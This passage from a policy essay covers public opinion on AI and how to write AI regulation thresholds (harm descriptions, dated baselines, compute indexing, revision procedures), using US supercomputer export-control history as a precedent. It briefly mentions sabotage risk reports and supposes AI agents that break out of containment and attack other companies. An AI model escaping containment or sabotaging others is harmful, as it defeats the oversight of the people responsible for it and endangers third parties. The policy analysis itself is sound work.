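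In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. Discounting AI's achievements might therefore make people worry less about losing their jobs, if it also made them expect less from AI. But a nurse can decide that proving theorems was always mechanical and still expect AI to take over much of her work.

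People can expect more from AI without fearing it more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the US public, although the experts expected much faster adoption. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

### Do people get used to each advance?

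Public concern about AI should fall between advances if people get used to them, but rise after each visible advance if these alarm people. The longest useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023.

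The figure has hardly moved since. It was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. In 2026, another 37% were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. AI improved greatly over those three years, but the trend looks more like one large change when AI became visible to everyone, followed by a plateau, than like steady habituation or growing alarm.

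Even that large change may have had another cause. In the first half of 2023, prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that such warnings can increase fear. The question also doesn't measure degrees of concern, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Pew conducted its latest survey before GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical discoveries of late 2026.

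*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that concern about AI appears to have risen in the few surveys that repeated their questions. By contrast, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found mixed views of AI and trends similar to those in its 2022 report.

There is some evidence that the public notices advances. Another 7,613 US adults answered Sacher and colleagues' questions in September, after OpenAI had released Astra and disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. A five-point change is unlikely to be chance in samples this large, though something other than OpenAI's news could have caused it. If people were dismissing AI's latest achievements, their expectations of future ones still rose.

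The AI effect can also distort polls. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an eight-country study of public opinion, warns that it makes what respondents mean by "AI" less clear. In GovAI's 2019 report, most Americans did not think Google Search or Google Translate used AI. Suppose a man likes translation software and fears chatbots. If he counts both as AI, he may tell a pollster he is equally concerned and excited. If he later stops thinking of translation as AI, he may say he is more concerned than excited, although his opinion of each product has not changed. In this case, redefinition would make the public look more worried.

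Using AI does not necessarily make people comfortable with it. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told Wiblin in 2025 that Americans are willing to use AI for daily chores but have persistent concerns about its effects on society. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of the research, found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about certain risks. This evidence is mostly correlational, and people who already like AI may choose to use it and learn about it more.

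The first widely visible AI product seems to have affected overall public concern more than any later advance. Personal experience better explains why people's expectations of AI differ so much. Neither finding depends on a change in the definition of intelligence.

### From concern to support for regulation

Most of what people fear from AI has little to do with whether it is intelligent. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans worried most about fake photos and audio manipulating an election, with almost 40% extremely concerned. A convincing fake can do the same damage whether or not anyone thinks the program that made it understands the picture. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fears were job loss, at 64%, and depending on AI to think, at 56%.

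Using US data from 2023, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who saw greater risks from AI were more likely to support regulating it, including both mild measures, such as slowing development, and bans. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. These are correlations, so they do not show that making someone more afraid of AI would change their views on policy.

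Low trust in AI companies may be one reason support for regulation is so broad. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that over 70% of respondents to Anthropic's survey wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Anthropic has a stake in these questions, but majorities also favoured regulation in earlier polls by others.

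Such general support does not show what people want regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, asked people how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". Someone worried about deepfakes and someone worried about superintelligence could both agree strongly but want very different laws.

This matters for laws with capability or compute thresholds, because those laws mostly address catastrophes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to build support for wider controls on AI. That might work, but voters worried about their children could be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, which would leave a law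 like SB 53 unchanged.

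## How to write thresholds that hold up when definitions change

Public support can help a law like SB 53 pass, but the law then has to keep covering the systems that worried people. Drafters can choose wording that depends less on changes in language, technology and tests. They can also settle in advance who may revise any wording that still depends on them, and on what evidence.

### Describing the harm

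A drafter can leave out the word "intelligence" and describe what must not happen. US law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any part of a toy that a child can reach. Bommasani and colleagues give this limit as an example of a threshold based on a product's properties. The limit does not depend on a definition of "dangerous toy", so a manufacturer gains nothing by arguing about that phrase. A similar AI rule might cover any model that "can enable a person with a biology degree to make a virus that could kill more than 50 people". The rule would still cover the same models if people later decided that biology does not require real intelligence.

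Words for harm, such as "catastrophic", can still mean different things in different documents. SB 53 counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its own policy for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles the legal meaning in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under the law but probably not under the policy. Writing a number of deaths into the threshold avoids this confusion.

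Testing for the outcome is much harder than writing it down. A chemist can measure the lead in a toy, but nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make and release a virus with a model's help, so evaluators have to infer the danger from safer tasks. The rule also covers only the harms its drafters thought of. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for incidents that damage life, property or finances, so that regulators can learn about dangers without listing every cause in advance. But regulators would learn about a new danger only after it had caused harm.

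### Comparing a model with a fixed date

A rule about AI help with weapons has to specify what the help is compared with. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares that help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose a rule covers any model that raises a weapons team's chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. The team has a 2% chance with the best AI of 2023, and each year's new model adds 2 points.

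| Best model of | Chance of success | Gain over the previous year's model | Gain over the best model of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2% | – | – |
| 2024 | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2025 | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 2026 | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 2027 | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |

If evaluators compare each model with the one before it, no model crosses the threshold, even after the team's chance of success has grown fivefold. The 2026 model does cross it if they use the best model of 2023 as the baseline.

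A threshold can also use a particular model as its baseline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The promise applied whether or not Anthropic could show that its models could not do a junior researcher's job. Comparing two models is much easier than comparing a model with a job, because evaluators can run both models side by side.

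An old baseline becomes harder to reconstruct over time, though. By 2030, few young biologists will have worked without newer AI, and developers may have withdrawn their 2023 models. A regulator would need to preserve working copies of those models, or detailed records of trials that used them. A threshold measured against an old baseline will also eventually cover models that add nothing to what people can already download for free. That is acceptable if the threshold only triggers a duty to report the danger, but a ban on releasing such a model would achieve little.

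A baseline tied to specific dates can still change if the document that sets it is revised. Anthropic used to measure the speed of AI research against the period from 2018 to early 2024, but in April 2026 it switched to an estimate of what progress would be without AI.

### Joining several triggers with "or"

A rule can apply to any model that meets at least one of several conditions, so a model that doesn't meet one may still meet another. Suppose each of three conditions misses 30% of dangerous models, and the misses are independent. Together they miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). However, if each also independently covers 10% of harmless models by mistake, together they cover about 27% of them.

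When one trigger in a rule misses a model, the others are usually more likely to miss it too. For example, a better training method lowers both the compute and the cost of training a model, so a rule with a trigger for each could miss the model on both. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining a threshold for general capability with others for specific risks, because a model trained on unusual data can be dangerous and still do badly on general tests. They also mention letting regulators with technical knowledge grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the burden on harmless systems.

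A threshold whose triggers are joined by "or" can be narrower than it looks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two such triggers, but the second, a dramatic acceleration of progress, has four conditions joined by "and". Two concern the speed of progress, one concerns its cause, and one concerns whether it will accelerate further. If the four conditions were independent, an evaluator who was 80% sure of each would be only 41% sure that the model met them all.

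### Warning levels and a change of default

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers the whole process from designing a weapon to using it. An evaluator can conclude that a model falls short by finding one essential step it cannot do, but needs evidence about every step to conclude that it has crossed. Warning levels below the main threshold can require action on partial evidence. A rule might have these levels:

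| Level | Evidence | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Trained volunteers finish a harmless substitute task in half the usual time | Tell the regulator and test more often |
| Serious warning | Volunteers need an expert's correction on fewer than one step in ten | Block dangerous conversations and bring in outside reviewers |
| Main threshold | The model can replace a scarce specialist throughout the process | Protect the model against the best-resourced attackers |

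Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but its July policy does not include any. The company already applies strong biological safeguards to models it places below the novel-weapons threshold. If the policy required those safeguards in writing at a warning level, outsiders could check whether the company had complied.

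Warning levels work badly if models improve so quickly that they skip one, or if every new model sets off the same warning and people stop paying attention. A company can also reword a warning level as easily as a main threshold.

Thresholds based on test scores are of little use once models pass all the tests. Regulators can prepare for this by writing rules that change the default when the best models all score highly on a test. For example, once the three best models all score above 90%, a rule could count any model scoring above 90% as having crossed the threshold unless its developer shows otherwise on a harder test approved by the regulator. The rule would cover some harmless models until the harder test was ready, so the duties it imposes before then should be easy to reverse.

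In October 2024, Anthropic gave up preset tests and instead required itself to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from its thresholds. It argued that preset tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

These are good reasons, but arguments are harder to compare than test scores. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest, based on an earlier AI rule in New York, that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

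### Two ways to index a compute threshold

Tax authorities often adjust thresholds for inflation every year. A legislature could index a compute threshold similarly, but it would first have to decide what to keep constant.

One option is to keep the ability constant. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *E* each year, the threshold has to fall by the same factor:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold ÷ *E*^*t*

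The other is to keep the number of covered models roughly constant. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of *G* each year, and smaller runs grow in proportion, the threshold has to rise by the same factor:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold × *G*^*t*

Ho and colleagues' central estimate for *E* is 6. For *G*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reports that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, which is about 4.5-fold a year. Rounding this to fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months, makes the arithmetic easier.

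| Years from now | Threshold that keeps the ability constant | Threshold that keeps the number of models constant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 24 times |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 576 times |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 | About 13,800 times |

The two thresholds move in opposite directions, and the gap between them grows by a factor of *E* × *G*, or 24, each year. A legislature that orders an agency to "update the threshold for technical progress" therefore hasn't specified whether to raise or lower it.

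If a threshold stays at 10^26 operations, the abilities of a model at the threshold and the threshold's size relative to the largest training runs both change. After two years, a model trained with 10^26 operations has abilities that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start, and the largest runs have grown sixteenfold.

Automatic formulas are risky because nobody knows the true rates of growth in training compute and efficiency. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and raises it fourfold a year, while the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^26 operations and only doubles each year. After three years, the threshold is 6.4 × 10^27, the largest run takes 4 × 10^27, and the law covers nobody. Lowering the threshold by formula is just as uncertain. MIRI's range for the yearly efficiency gain, from 2 to 200 times, would put next year's threshold anywhere between 5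 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^25.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using observed results instead. A regulator would choose a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. If the first model to reach the score took 10^26 operations and a later one took 3 × 10^25, the regulator might lower the threshold to 10^25 to leave a safety margin. The regulator wouldn't have to guess *E*, but the threshold would change only after somebody had trained the more efficient model and reported its compute honestly. The method also stops working if the tests saturate.

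A law could use both kinds of threshold for different duties. A threshold that rises with the industry could determine which developers need a full safety framework, while one that falls as efficiency improves could trigger a quick test for dangerous abilities. The quick test would have to be very cheap because it would soon apply to many small models.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and add new benchmarks by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislation gives it, though Parliament can object. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes in its yearly report but cannot make them.

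Suppose that in March 2027 evaluators find that a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations can help people make a biological weapon. The model is below both the EU's and California's training compute thresholds.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials cover this model individually? | Yes, the Commission can designate it | No |
| Who can lower the threshold? | The Commission | The legislature |
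| What happens next? | The Commission can start drafting a delegated act | The department can recommend a change in its report due by January 2028 |
| When might a new figure apply? | Possibly within months | January 2029, if the legislature acts in 2028 |

If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers would need only about a twenty-seventh as much compute to reach the same ability by January 2029. California would have lowered its threshold to cover a model that they could by then match with about 2 × 10^23 operations.

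The EU can raise or lower its threshold faster than California can. If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would lose its presumption of systemic risk without a vote on a new law. California's legislators would have to vote publicly to loosen their rule. It makes sense to let an agency act quickly when it wants to cover more systems, and to require more scrutiny when it wants to cover fewer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does the reverse, since it would let an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

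### What happened to the computer export limits

US export limits on supercomputers are a long-running precedent for revising a threshold based on computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limits above which exporters needed a licence. The limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, so they applied to a computer's speed rather than the total work it did. From 1996 onwards, the figures below are for countries such as China, India and Russia. Other histories date some of the changes up to a year earlier.

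| Date | Limit | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Original definition |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Powerful computers were spreading worldwide |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Rapid change in the computer industry |
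| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The president thought the controls no longer had a meaningful standard |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Faster machines would soon be widely available |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | A more accurate measure, and foreign machines were widely available |

The 2002 limit was almost a thousand times the original. Much of this increase was unavoidable because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit for military buyers would have applied to ordinary office machines.

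Congress had tried to make officials justify each change. A defence act passed in November 1997 required the president to report whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, list every militarily significant use of those machines, and assess the effect on national security. At first, a higher threshold for notifying the government of exports could take effect only six months after the report. Under the text in *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, an export above the threshold needed a licence if any of several officials, including the secretaries of defence and energy, objected in writing.

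GAO, Congress's audit office, repeatedly examined the government's reasons. *Export Controls*, a 1998 audit, found that the Stanford University study behind the 1996 change lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that nobody could control these computers. A second audit, also titled *Export Controls*, found in December 2000 that buyers could link uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS had become an invalid measure. The president's reports that year had not considered clusters and discussed only some of the military uses.

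The 2002 change was the least well supported. Officials predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling servers running at 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making them. The revision had begun with a letter from an industry coalition, and Commerce Department officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally.

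In response, the State Department argued that clusters made the limit unenforceable anyway, although a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. In 2006, the Defense Department also said it was impractical to list every military use of computers. That is a reasonable objection to the law, but the president's report did not ask Congress to change the requirement, as GAO noted in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

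GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006, yet the changes went ahead because the law required a report but not approval. If an AI law only requires a company or agency to explain why it is changing a threshold, the public may have a record of bad reasons but no power to stop the change.

### Keeping the old threshold until someone else agrees

A stricter procedure would keep the old threshold in force until an outside body, such as a regulator, a legislature or a panel of independent experts, approved the new one. Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a change when it already applies.

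Delaying a revision can be harmful when it improves safety. The May 2026 weapons revision made some parts of the threshold stricter and others looser, so the outside body could not simply approve or delay it. During the review, the rule could instead apply to any model covered by either the old or the new text. That would include both a model that replaces a rare specialist and one that only speeds up an expert team. But if "significantly help" were read literally, the rule would also continue to cover every useful chatbot, so the reviewers would need a deadline.

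The export controls suggest how long agreement can take. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 without the consensus of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls. The group revised its own list in December 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) put that revision into effect a year later, raising the general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. During a two-year wait, an AI developer would probably replace the model in question several times.

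Approval is also only as reliable as the approving body's information, and a panel that sees only the company's own summary of its tests may approve almost anything.

### Showing what a change does to past models

GAO's 2006 audit included a simple calculation that any regulator could require. The Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions since 2002, and GAO found that 28 would no longer need a licence under the new threshold. Readers can understand that result even if they find weighted teraflops confusing.

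An AI company could do the same by applying the old and new wording to its last twenty models and explaining every difference. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of most versions of its policy. These show the changed words, but readers must work out for themselves which models the changes affect.

The comparison should come before the decision, but the president had already chosen the new limit when GAO published its calculation. A company or regulator would also need to keep old test results in enough detail to judge them again.

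Checking only past models can give false reassurance. A list drawn up in May 2026 might have shown that the weapons revision affected no existing model, but the revision could well have changed the result for Mythos 5, which came later. Adding some hypothetical models slightly stronger than the best existing one would help, because a company would have to state in advance how it would classify them.

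### The case for letting thresholds move

Procedures that make a threshold hard to change also make its mistakes hard to correct. The export limit of 28,000 MTOPS burdened companies that sold single machines, but it did not stop buyers from building faster clusters. GAO recommended in December 2000 that experts look for a better approach. The Commerce Department convened a panel in 2004, and a new unit replaced MTOPS in 2006, more than five years after experts had agreed that the old one was invalid. If AI training became six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost 8,000-fold during a five-year delay.

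Company policies have had similar problems. Anthropic's first policy specified, for example, that testers should use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. The company later removed such figures because new research can make a method outdated. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid". A developer that has to follow an obsolete testing method may have less time to look for new dangers.

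Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. Brundage and colleagues warn that a metric that works today may work less well in a year. These arguments are convincing for tests, numbers and units, which are all proxies for the harm, but weaker for the harm itself. Better algorithms may be a good reason to stop using 10^26 operations as a threshold, but they do not make a weapon that could kill 50 people more acceptable. A legislature can write the harm into the statute and let an agency revise how it detects that harm.

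The list of harms in a statute will still need some changes. A statute that mentions only biological weapons will not cover AI agents that break out of containment and attack other companies. Adding a new harm should therefore be easier than removing an old one.

### Testing the designs against four changes

The table compares the designs under four kinds of change: the May 2026 rewording of the weapons criteria, a sixfold yearly drop in the compute needed to reach a given ability, the order that renamed all AI "Super Intelligence", and a test on which every leading model gets nearly full marks.

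| Design | Reworded weapons criteria | Efficiency drift | Renaming of AI | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the harmful outcome | Weak, because a company can reword the description | Holds, because a cheap model counts too | Holds | Fails if nobody can measure the outcome |
| Dated baseline | Protects the comparison but not the other words | Holds | Holds if the rule lists the old models by name | Helps only if a test can still detect the difference |
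| Several triggers joined by "or" | Another trigger may still cover the model | Holds if one trigger does not use compute | Fails if any trigger uses the word "superintelligence" | Holds if another trigger does not need the test |
| Warning levels | Weak, because a company can reword them too | Holds if the levels measure ability | Holds | Lighter duties continue, but nobody can tell how far above the level a model is |
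| Developer must prove safety after saturation | Weak, because the developer argues against the new wording | Works only for models that somebody tests | No effect | Holds, but covers some harmless models |
| Compute threshold that falls with efficiency | No effect | Holds, but covers more and more models | No effect | Fails if the regulator uses the same test to set the number |
| Compute threshold that rises with the industry | No effect | Fails, and misses more each year | No effect | No effect |
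| Old threshold stays until an outside body agrees | Holds until the body approves the change | Harmful if it preserves an outdated number | Holds if the body also reviews definitions in other documents | May delay a better test |
| Publish results for past models | Reveals the change but does not stop it | Helps only if someone repeats the comparison every year | Reveals immediately that the rule covers spam filters | Shows whether a replacement test is stricter |

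The renaming of AI shows how one badly chosen trigger can spoil an otherwise well-designed rule. Suppose a law covers any model that can help make a biological weapon *or* is a "superintelligence". If an agency adopted the order's definition of superintelligence, the law would cover every spam filter, however carefully the first trigger was worded. If the law instead required both conditions, the new definition would do little damage, but under the older definition, a dangerous model that was not superintelligent would not be covered.

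Three of the designs together handle most of these changes. A threshold that describes the harm still applies when the name changes or models get cheaper. Requiring outside approval prevents a company from loosening that description on its own, and shifting the burden of proof prevents a saturated test from letting every model through.

None of the three makes anyone test a cheap model from a developer the regulator has never heard of. A falling compute threshold could, but only if the developer reported its training run. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, after three years the regulator would be asking for reports on runs as small as about a seventh the size of DeepSeek-V3's.
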